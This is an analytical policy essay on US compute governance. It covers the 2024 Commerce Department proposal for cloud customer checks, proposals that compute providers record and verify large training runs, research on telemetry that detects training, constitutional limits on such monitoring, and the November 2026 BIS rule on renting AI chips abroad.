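President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed at the end of October 2023. Besides setting the reporting duties for developers, it told the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers identify customers and report such training.

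### What the January 2024 proposal would have required

The Commerce Department combined the two orders in a single proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. It set no minimum size and included free trials, as well as services that have little to do with AI, such as those that store copies of web pages near their readers.

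Every provider would have to write a customer identification programme. To help work out which customers were foreign, it would collect from every customer, including Americans, at least a name, address, means and source of payment, e-mail address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would then verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign beneficial owners, defined by the same 25 per cent test that banks use. The Department left out national identity numbers as too burdensome to check.

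Providers could choose their own methods as long as they had a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have to decide in advance when to refuse or close an account, keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, and certify every year that the programme was up to date. The certificate would include how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

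The proposal treated American resellers as providers. Foreign resellers lay outside direct American control, so the Department would rely on the providers that supplied them to enforce the rules through contracts. A provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran a programme of the same standard, and it would have to give the Department a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If it received evidence that a reseller had no working programme, it would have to end the relationship within thirty days.

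The scheme did not count foreign subsidiaries of American providers as American providers. This addressed an industry complaint but left a large gap, because the scheme was aimed at foreign customers.

Providers would have a separate duty to report a foreign customer's identity and the existence of a training run to the Department. The duty would apply whenever a provider knew of a deal that could let the customer train a large AI model capable of aiding or automating cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by deliberately not looking. The proposal did not set a compute threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would publish the technical conditions later and revise them as technology changed. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial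 Intelligence* that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification duties for itself, for a type of account or customer, or for a particular foreign reseller. It would have to show that it followed good security practices against abuse, and the Secretary would consult the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence before deciding. The Secretary could also take two "special measures", one against foreign persons with a pattern of malicious use and one against whole countries that were a significant source of it. Under either measure, the Secretary could forbid American providers to open or keep the accounts concerned, or set conditions on them.

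Failing to set up a programme, certify it or report a training run would be a violation. Under the emergency powers statute, wilful violations can bring up to twenty years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Civil penalties can reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. For a frontier training run, twice the value could be well over $100 million.

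### Objections, and a rule left unfinished

The Department had asked for comments in September 2021, before AI was part of the plan, and received 21. Many supported keeping better records. Sceptics argued that competent hackers would get past identity checks, so the burden would fall on everyone else. Some expected the special measures alone to drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. Some also worried about European privacy law. Some commenters wanted a wide exemption for providers with good security, while others opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the purpose.

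The 2024 text addressed some of this with flexible methods and exemptions, but its breadth raised new questions. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* highlighted the "expansive" definition of the services covered and the possibility of compulsory audits and government approval of each company's programme. The Department had asked for comments on both ideas without committing to either.

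The Department's cost estimate is hard to rely on as a forecast. It ranges from about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year, mainly because the Department did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. It assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and that each check would take twenty minutes. The number of accounts looks far too low for the largest cloud providers. Even the highest estimate is less than 0.5 per cent of what American financial companies reportedly spent on their own customer checks in 2022.

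Another objection is that such checks amount to surveillance. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) argues that the government would learn who the customers were but nothing about the content of their work, and that banks do the same without anyone calling it surveillance of customers' finances. The first claim seems right for the 2024 proposal, but the comparison with banks is more doubtful, because banks file suspicious activity reports that secretly describe customers' transactions to the government.

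Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024. President Trump's revocation of Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the basis for the AI training reports and for much of the duty on foreign resellers. Order 13984, which Trump had issued himself, remained in force. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a 2025 message to Congress, still cited it as part of the national emergency on cyberattacks. The Department could therefore still finish the part of the rule requiring basic identity checks. As far as public records show, it had neither finished the rule nor withdrawn it by late 2026. The database of AI laws and policies AGORA lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

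American providers still have no general duty to verify their customers, though the November 2026 rule on renting AI chips abroad introduced customer checks for foreign data centres. The article in Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. This came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. Verification alone would not have prevented the rental, which was legal at the time, but it would have left a record that officials could have used to decide whether to object.

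### A payment and a rented server

The comparison with banks works well for checking identity, because a company that can prove to a bank who owns it can give the same documents to a cloud provider. The comparison works less well for what happens after the account opens.

A bank's record of a payment shows the sender, recipient, amount and date. The payment usually goes to another regulated bank, which has its own duty to know the recipient. Laundering laws concern the movement of money itself, so the bank's records contain much of the evidence. A cloud provider's records show which chips a customer rented, how they were connected and for how long, but any danger lies in what the customer computed. A thousand chips running for a month might be training a model that finds weaknesses in software, or running a retailer's chatbot. Egan and Heim admit that a provider will have difficulty verifying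 a customer's stated purpose. For now, confidential computing makes that harder, because it mainly keeps the provider from seeing the customer's data.

Banks also report to a central unit, FinCEN, which can notice one person using six banks. No similar unit exists for cloud providers. Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a cash deposit, because the chips have to sit close together with fast links between them, but a developer can split it over time. It could rent 20,000 H100s from one provider for ninety days, save the half-trained model, and continue on the same number of chips at another provider. Each provider would see about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, although the whole run would exceed the 10²⁶ threshold that Order 14110 set for developers.

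Suspending a cloud customer also differs from freezing a bank account, because the bank still holds the money. The cloud provider can stop further work, but the customer may already have moved the finished model elsewhere.

Customer checks are in some respects easier for cloud providers than for banks. The technology newsletter Interconnected pointed out in 2023 that the United States had more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of clouds that mattered for AI, and that these clouds already handled strict compliance demands from the banks they served. Large training runs are also few and slow, so a provider has weeks to ask questions about a ninety-day run, whereas a bank may have seconds to judge a payment. An order for 20,000 chips goes through a sales team that will want to know who is paying, so the provider probably already knows its direct customer. A legal duty would mainly require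 the provider to also find out who is behind that customer and report to the government.

Interconnected nevertheless argued that a compute threshold was the wrong trigger because the customer's identity is what matters. American officials would want to know about a terrorist group or a blacklisted company running even a tiny job. The Shenzhen case supports this, since no threshold aimed at frontier models would have caught it. Reuters put the contract at about $28,000, which would buy some thousands of chip-hours, while the ninety-day run in the example uses 43 million.

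I think the main choice the 2024 proposal avoided was between monitoring the training of frontier models and keeping hackers and blacklisted companies off American servers altogether. Monitoring training would require providers to examine perhaps a few dozen customers. The poor record of the banks is not much of a guide to that task, since banks are searching for rare criminals among hundreds of millions of accounts. To keep out hackers and blacklisted companies, providers would have to check every foreign customer, however small. They would then face the same problem as the banks, because they would have to detect false names and shell companies among a great many honest customers.

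Cloud providers would also have the same reason as banks to de-risk. A start-up in Lagos or Karachi that spends $200 a month on servers brings in little profit, so a provider that feared a penalty might find it cheaper to refuse all customers from some countries. The proposal did require each programme to describe "measures for redress" for legitimate customers who failed the checks, but the provider would design those measures itself, so the start-up would be appealing to the company that had turned it away.

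## The 2024 proposal to make compute providers record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

An identity check gives a cloud provider very little information about what a customer does with the provider's chips. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, proposes that compute providers also protect AI models from theft, keep records of large customers' computing, verify what those customers report, and cut off the ones that break the rules. The proposal would supplement regulation of AI developers and would apply only to the few customers with enough compute for frontier AI. Heim and colleagues offer it as a concept for debate and say it isn't ready to become policy.

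### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

The weights of a frontier model are worth stealing, and they are stored on the provider's machines. As a securer, the provider would guard the building, keep the hardware's built-in software up to date, separate customers' work and run the firewalls. Large providers already do all this, and none of it requires reading customers' data. Heim and colleagues think these defences probably stop opportunistic attackers if the customer also follows good practice, but call them "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. The law would need to set a higher security standard for any provider that can host frontier training, much as American rules already do for data centres holding medical records or defence data.

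A record keeper stores information that its business produces anyway, such as who rented which hardware and for how long. Governments could use totals from many providers to see where compute is going. If a model later caused serious harm, investigators could trace who had trained it and on whose machines. Detailed records could stay with the provider until a regulator obtained a warrant. The law would have to specify what providers keep and for how long, and extend the duty to domestic customers. Under President Biden's order and the Commerce Department's proposed rule, providers were to report only on foreign customers, and American developers were to report on themselves.

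Verifying takes more effort, because the provider has to compare what a customer claims with its own measurements. Suppose a developer says it is training several models, each too small to report. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim, ask for an explanation if it doesn't, and go to the regulator if the explanation is poor. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, like selective tax audits, for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. The provider could report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so officials would not receive every customer's figures. Biden's order required developers to report their training compute, any use of biological data and their safety-test results, but specified no way to check these reports.

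As an enforcer, the provider could withhold chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could also slow a job down, stop it, or close the account, which providers do routinely. To refuse to run one particular model while still serving the customer's other work, a provider would currently have to look at the customer's code or data.

Enforcement also had the least legal support. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found no explicit American authority for making a provider stop a training run because the model might later be misused. The emergency powers behind the proposed rule cover only foreign persons, and only while a president keeps a national emergency in force. The Defense Production Act, which Biden's order used for its reporting duties, lets officials demand information from industry but does not set up continuous supervision. The paper therefore recommends new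 legislation with formal rules on who may use how much compute, and a procedure for appeals. It also recommends oversight of the providers themselves, through inspections, whistleblower protection and possibly licences.

In these roles, the provider acts for the state. But Heim and colleagues also encourage providers to write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them on their own initiative, which would make them private rule-makers as well. The same staff would then use the same measurements to enforce both the state's rules and the provider's. A developer that lost access to chips would need to know which rules it had broken, because a statutory appeal might not cover the provider's terms.

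### What a provider would know about 10,000 chips

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days, half as many as in the earlier example. At the chip's more exact 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and again at 40 per cent of that speed, the total is

10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is three times the European threshold of 10²⁵ and about a third of the former American one of 10²⁶.

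The provider needs only a rough estimate of the 40 per cent. The customer would pass the European figure even if the chips averaged just 13 per cent of their peak, which is well below what large training runs achieve. At full speed throughout, they would reach 7.7 × 10²⁵, still short of the American figure. But an H100 can work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of their training, so the provider would need to know the precision to rule out 10²⁶ completely.

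The paper overestimates how many chips it takes to reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It says that reaching it in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s running at 34 per cent of peak. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second per chip, 60,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and some 38,000 would be enough. More customers could therefore reach the threshold than the paper implies, though still not many.

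Heim and colleagues worked out what providers already hold from the privacy policies of large and small companies and from six interviews, which they finished in February 2024. Applied to this customer, their findings look like this:

| Type of record | Does the provider already have it? | What it would show here |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who ordered the chips, if the details are true |
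| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The number and type of chips, and so the most computing they could have done |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines were working together, and roughly how hard |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some providers do | A better figure than the assumed 40 per cent, and signs of training |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the model was for and what it learned from |

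The customer could have used the chips in at least three ways that would produce the same bill. It may have trained one model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten models with 3 × 10²⁴ each, none of which would reach the European threshold. It may also have trained nothing and spent the 90 days answering users' questions with a model it already had. The provider needs the power and traffic records to tell these apart. In a single large run, thousands of chips stay about equally busy for weeks and exchange data in regular patterns.

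Even if the provider establishes that this was one training run, it won't know the model's purpose. The run is 300 times above the lower threshold that Biden's order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but well below the general threshold. Whether the developer had to report it therefore depended on the training data, which the provider could not see. The provider could not identify a safety test from the records either, because a test is a small job compared with training and looks like any other use of the chips on a bill.

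### Telling training apart from other work

Answering a question takes only a forward pass, in which data flows through the model to produce an output. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and a step that updates the weights. These extra steps affect a chip's power draw and memory activity. A provider could look for those effects without reading any data.

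The best evidence available to Heim and colleagues came from research computers, where classifiers had sorted AI jobs by type of model with about 95 per cent accuracy. They warned that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for a system that reports companies to a regulator, and that real customers' work would vary more than the researchers' samples. They suggested that providers build classifiers for their own hardware, ask large customers to declare what they are running, and follow up when a declaration does not match the classifier's result.

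Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported stronger results in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 jobs on nine models of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it did about as well on models of chip that were not in its training data.

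The classifier also labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. If that rate held for whole jobs, a provider running 1,000 large non-training jobs would wrongly flag about 30. A provider that watches a job for weeks could presumably do better than a classifier judging 30 seconds at a time. The largest systems in the test had eight chips, so the test did not directly measure accuracy on a cluster of 10,000, although Rahman and Tajdari found training easier to recognise when several chips worked together.

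The readings are useful only if nobody has altered them. Tampering is less of a problem when a provider monitors a customer, because the provider usually controls the machine. It is a serious problem when a regulator monitors the provider, or a developer with its own data centre. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore tests measurements taken from outside the chip. A probe clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update of the weights.

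Heim and colleagues' idea of customer declarations has also now been tested. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of one H200 during permitted work and then looked for anything that did not match, an approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training, typically within three seconds of the start. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine the readings from all the chips in a job before acting on an alarm.

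Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards. The method also depends on complete and honest recordings of the permitted work. In all three studies the researchers tried disguising the training, and the two methods that relied on labelled examples were less reliable against some disguises. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, studied the harder case in which a monitor can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it, and found that timing and memory measurements can still give statistical signs of heavy use.

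These results make the verifier role more plausible than it was in 2024, at least for checking whether a chip is being used for training. In the example, the size of the customer's order would already have made a provider suspect a large training run, so the new methods would be most useful for confirming that suspicion or for clearing a company that was only serving users. They don't help a provider verify purpose, data or safety tests.

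### Encryption and the American constitution

Heim and colleagues hope to answer those questions with confidential computing. Recent chips, including the H100, can run a job in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, then issue a signed statement about what ran there. Software for auditing models in this way existed in 2024, but nobody had fully validated it in commercial use, and methods for proving what data went into a training run were even less developed.

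Until those methods mature, a government that wanted to know about training data might order providers to build a way to access it. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that such an order would probably violate the US Constitution.

Lu's first argument rests on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company may search where the police may not, unless it is acting as the government's agent. American courts have drawn this distinction mostly in cases about images of child abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Miller* an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned for known images, since no statute required the scan. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024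 proposal would have satisfied the Fourth Amendment for the same reason, because providers had to report training runs they knew about but had no duty to search for them. If providers had to inspect training data, however, a court could easily conclude that they were acting for the government, since they do not inspect it for their own purposes.

The Fourth Amendment would therefore generally not limit a provider that examined a customer's work to enforce its own terms, but it would apply if Congress ordered the examination. Customers could end up better protected from examinations ordered by the government than from those a provider chose to make.

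The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation for the numbers they dial, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Lu puts the amount of compute a customer buys in the same category, so the government could probably learn about the 10,000 chips and the 90 days without a warrant. Encrypted training data is more like the contents of a locked briefcase. The Supreme Court has not ruled on encryption, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting data does not create a reasonable expectation of privacy, any more than writing in a foreign language does. Lu answers that the Court has since given more protection to digital records, for instance by requiring a warrant to search a mobile phone.

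Her second argument rests on the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. The government may require a business to disclose plain facts if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome, and Lu expects a log of chips and hours to qualify. An opinion on whether a customer's model could assist cyberattacks might not qualify, because the provider would be guessing. The 2024 proposal came close to calling for such opinions.

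Lu also argues that an order to write decryption software would be compelled speech, since courts have treated some computer code as expression and the software would contradict the provider's promises to its customers. This seems the weaker of the two arguments, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool looks more like the second. The best-known dispute, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple help unlock a gunman's iPhone, ended without a ruling because the FBI unlocked it another way.

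Heim and colleagues agree with much of this objection. They call direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and their proposal relies on records that providers mostly hold already. They add that the scheme would cover a small number of large companies, whereas European privacy law mainly protects individuals. The proposal and the objection would therefore allow providers to use roughly the same information about chips, hours, power and traffic.

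The privacy risk of readings taken inside a server is harder to judge. Rahman and Tajdari say theirs do not capture content, but Heim and colleagues concede that some technical data could reveal details of a customer's work. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other researchers who recovered parts of a model's design, and even users' text, from physical signals. A monitor that takes one coarse reading a second is probably harmless, but one that takes readings from a power cable millions of times a second may need legal limits on who keeps the recordings.

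Lu also notes that staying within the safe categories has a drawback, because the easiest things to measure may not be the most closely related to risk. A regulator who receives only data on chips and hours will learn that somebody trained a large model, but will have to ask the developer about everything else.

### Why the scheme needs more than one country

A developer that dislikes American monitoring could rent chips elsewhere. Heim and colleagues think a country acting alone would lose business to laxer ones, and that the riskiest projects would be the most likely to leave. They call international harmonisation essential.

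Even foreign customers with nothing to hide would have reasons to leave. The paper cites 2022 American surveillance orders that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. A provider that reported on its European customers to the US government could expect a similar legal challenge.

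One solution Heim and colleagues propose is for providers to report to the customer's own government if it is an ally, and for that government to share some of the information with the United States. They also propose relying on confidential computing, since nobody can force a provider to hand over data it cannot read. They put more faith in this than in promises of neutrality. Microsoft suggested in 2017 that technology companies should become a "Digital Switzerland" and take no side in cyberattacks, but in 2022 it helped defend Ukraine's government networks against Russia.

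The paper uses the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates the rules on money laundering, as a model for setting common standards. It describes the comparison as imperfect. Most governments want to stop terrorists from moving money, but some doubt that AI is dangerous and might advertise light regulation to attract data centres, as Ireland used low corporate taxes to attract multinationals.

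The paper's stronger incentive is a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate monitoring. This could work while the United States and its allies control chip manufacturing. It could also damage American chip companies and encourage other countries to develop their own supplies. In 2024, India, Britain and Japan were already exploring ways to expand their domestic computing capacity, which would make them less dependent on the club.

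Harmonising the rules would remove most of a developer's opportunity to avoid them by moving elsewhere. It would also leave the scheme heavily dependent on governments, because providers that can measure a training run and switch it off still cannot negotiate a treaty or decide which countries may buy chips.

### When more of the computing happens after training

The thresholds in these rules count the compute used to train a model. That made sense when developers improved their models mainly by training them for longer. Developers now also get better answers by letting a trained model work longer on each problem, which uses more compute during inference (running the model).

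Suppose the customer trains a model on its 10,000 chips for 90 days, then runs it on the same chips for the next 90. If the chips stay equally busy, the customer uses about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each period, but a training threshold counts only the FLOP used for training. Another developer might use less compute for training and more for inference, get similar results on difficult problems, and stay below the threshold without trying to.

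The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, so a training run can contain a lot of inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary", and that the two may become harder for classifiers to separate as they converge. It also notes uncertainty about which operations to count in models that use only some of their parts for each answer. Researchers had not yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

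This is a serious problem for a fixed training threshold but a smaller one for the idea of using providers, because they also measure compute during inference. Heim and colleagues note that the amount of inference is related to how many copies of a model are running and how fast they work. They suggest that rules on models in use could also consider whether a model has internet access and how much it does without supervision. A provider could help measure compute, but it would mostly have to rely on the developer for information about the other two factors.

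A threshold on total compute would cover inference, but it would also cover many companies that only run popular services. Those companies would have to explain their compute use to their provider, and the provider would have to judge their explanations. One attraction of the 2024 proposal was that it would identify a few customers by size alone. That becomes harder as ordinary use of AI starts to require clusters as large as those used for training.

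## The November 2026 US rule on renting AI chips abroad

By late 2026 the United States still had no general rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their customers, but it did have a rule for data centres abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, limits how much AI computing power a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a US licence. It also requires whoever sells chips to that data centre to find out who its customers are. It is an interim final rule, so BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change it.

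The rule applies to any company headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. It also applies to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The rule therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm, even if all the subsidiary's employees are Singaporean.

### When renting out a computer was not an export

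In January 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power is not an export, because the company sends the user no goods, software or technology. The user sends in work and gets back results, while the machine stays where it is. BIS confirmed this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The opinion became important once the United States limited sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and, a year later, extended the limits to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Chinese companies could still rent the chips, a gap that Egan and Heim had pointed out, and data centres in neighbouring countries supplied the rentals. The National Law Review (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

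In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners. Most other countries could have expected approval up to a national cap. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of approved data-centre operator. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could have applied for a "universal" authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Such a company would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. Companies from elsewhere could have applied for a "national" authorisation, which would have covered named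 places up to a set size.

Under that rule, officials would have examined an operator once, then relied on it to police its own data centres and report regularly. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally abolishes the earlier rule, including its category of approved operator.

BIS took a different approach to sales inside China in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain chips would be refused with case-by-case review. The conditions include a limit on total shipments of a chip to China and Macau, which may not exceed half of what American customers receive. The buyer must also run "rigorous" KYC procedures that keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A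 Chinese data centre that wants Nvidia chips under this policy therefore has to screen its users by American criteria.

### Twelve million units of processing performance

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted-country companies more than a certain amount of computing power. As in the 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable. BIS decides on applications case by case, and none of its usual licence exceptions applies.

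The limit is 12 million aggregate TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

so a data centre that rents 758 H100s to Chinese companies has just passed the limit. The National Law Review puts the number at 334 for Nvidia's newer B200 and 223 for the B300.

If the 758 chips train a model for a year at 40 per cent of peak speed, they perform

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

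This falls just short of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and is of the same order of magnitude as the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The 758 chips supply 6.6 million chip-hours a year, so a Chinese developer that stayed just below the limit could still complete two runs of that size a year, not counting failed attempts and earlier research.

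A frontier training run needs far more chips than this. The cluster of 20,000 H100s in the earlier example is about 26 times the limit, and 758 chips would take more than six years to do the work that cluster does in ninety days. The limit therefore looks very low as a barrier to frontier training, and it will affect many customers with ordinary commercial projects. It makes more sense given BIS's other stated aim of controlling the running of advanced models, since a few hundred chips can serve a finished model to many people.

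The limit applies to the capacity a customer can use at any one time, whereas the American and European training thresholds count operations over a whole training run. A data centre can calculate this capacity from the rental contract. It doesn't need to estimate how heavily the chips were used or distinguish training from inference, which avoids the main difficulty with training thresholds. The disadvantage is that a customer can rent 750 H100s for ten years without reaching the limit.

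The low limit also seems inconsistent with the January policy. According to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a repost of a news report, a congressional committee released data showing that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is more than a thousand times 758. BIS could answer that it examined those sales in advance and attached conditions, whereas rentals in Malaysia needed no approval from Washington. That is a good argument about supervision, but restricting such small rentals while licensing so many sales seems unlikely to do much to limit China's total supply of compute.

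### Linked data centres and shopping recommendations

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single whole, so splitting chips between them does not avoid the limit. A connection over the internet is enough for data centres to count as linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computers that serve restricted-country customers from the rest.

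The limit also appears to apply to the combined rentals of all restricted-country customers at a site. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the calculation this way, although BIS's own introduction refers in places to a single "entity". If WilmerHale is right, ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each at the same data centre would put it over the limit.

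However, nobody adds up what one customer rents from unconnected companies. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators and have 7,000, unless BIS treated the developer's own software as the link between them. The developer could not easily use such scattered chips for one large training run, but they would work well for running a finished model or many small experiments. To catch this, operators would have to compare customer lists, as Egan and Heim proposed for cloud providers in 2023.

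Under this part of the rule, a data centre needs no licence to supply restricted-country companies with any amount of computing for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users, as long as it reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that systems with generative models do not qualify. BIS considers recommender systems harmless to national security.

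This exemption is likely to be the hardest part of the rule to check. Many large internet companies run both recommender systems and chatbots and train both on the same chips, so the provider would mostly have to rely on the customer to say which one it is training.

### A chip seller has to know its customer's customers

Suppose a data-centre operator in Japan orders 2,000 H100s from a Taiwanese server maker and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a software company in Singapore. Before the rule, the server maker had to make sure the operator was not Chinese, but it could usually ignore the software company.

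The server maker now has to obtain enough information about the operator's KYC checks to show BIS if asked. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the operator's customers. If the software company has a parent in Shanghai, its 1,000 chips count towards the limit. They come to 15.8 million TPP, so the server maker needs a licence before it ships.

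The rule can cover a customer even if its owner is Singaporean. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's view that the rule also covers a customer that trains models for a restricted-country company, helps to train them, or supplies that company with models. The operator therefore needs to know who owns its customer and whom the customer works for. The server maker, two steps away, has to rely on what the operator found out.

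The operator may not want to answer, perhaps because it has promised its customers confidentiality or fears that the server maker will pass their names to a competitor. If the operator refuses or is unable to answer, BIS treats that as a warning sign and presumes the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt, get a licence or give up the sale, even though ignorance of a customer's business would normally protect it from blame.

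BIS thus has a Taiwanese supplier question a Japanese data centre operator about a Singaporean company, so no American official needs to visit any of them. Sending inspectors into a Japanese data centre without Japan's permission would be awkward for BIS. A supplier can ask for the documents inspectors would want as a condition of sale, and the operator will probably hand them over because it needs the chips.

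The server maker and the operator are both intermediaries, in Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal's terms. BIS sets the limit, names the countries and specifies what the checks must cover. The companies have to decide how much evidence is "sufficient" and when they have resolved a warning sign, so their compliance departments will set much of the practical standard.

As with banks, those departments have more to fear from wrongly approving a request than from wrongly refusing one. The rule lets a data centre rent chips to Chinese customers up to the limit without a licence, and apply for a licence to go above it. But *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, by Okun and Viterale, quotes Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, summing up the message to companies as "you can't have Chinese customers, period". If chip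 sellers come to the same conclusion, they will enforce a stricter rule than the one BIS wrote, and a company wrongly suspected of Chinese ownership will have to persuade the data centre that it isn't Chinese-owned.

### Chips that are already installed

The duty also applies if a data centre starts renting more than the limit to restricted-country companies after its chips arrive. BIS considers this change of use a "transfer" within the country, which needs a licence even if the chips don't move. The duty falls on whoever owns or operates the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Sellers who ship without a licence have to warn the buyer of this requirement, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

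Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not say exactly which prohibition such a licence would lift. In practice, the threat is that the data centre will get no more American chips. That should worry an operator that plans to expand or needs to replace ageing hardware much more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

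The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the rule, and the American provider would have no general duty to establish who owns the company. A Japanese operator renting it the same number of chips would need to trace the company's ownership and obtain a licence. The unfinished 2024 proposal would have closed part of this gap.

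### Five countries, and an exclusion for American companies

A second licence requirement depends on the chips' destination, regardless of who will use them. Companies now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk that someone will divert them to China. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

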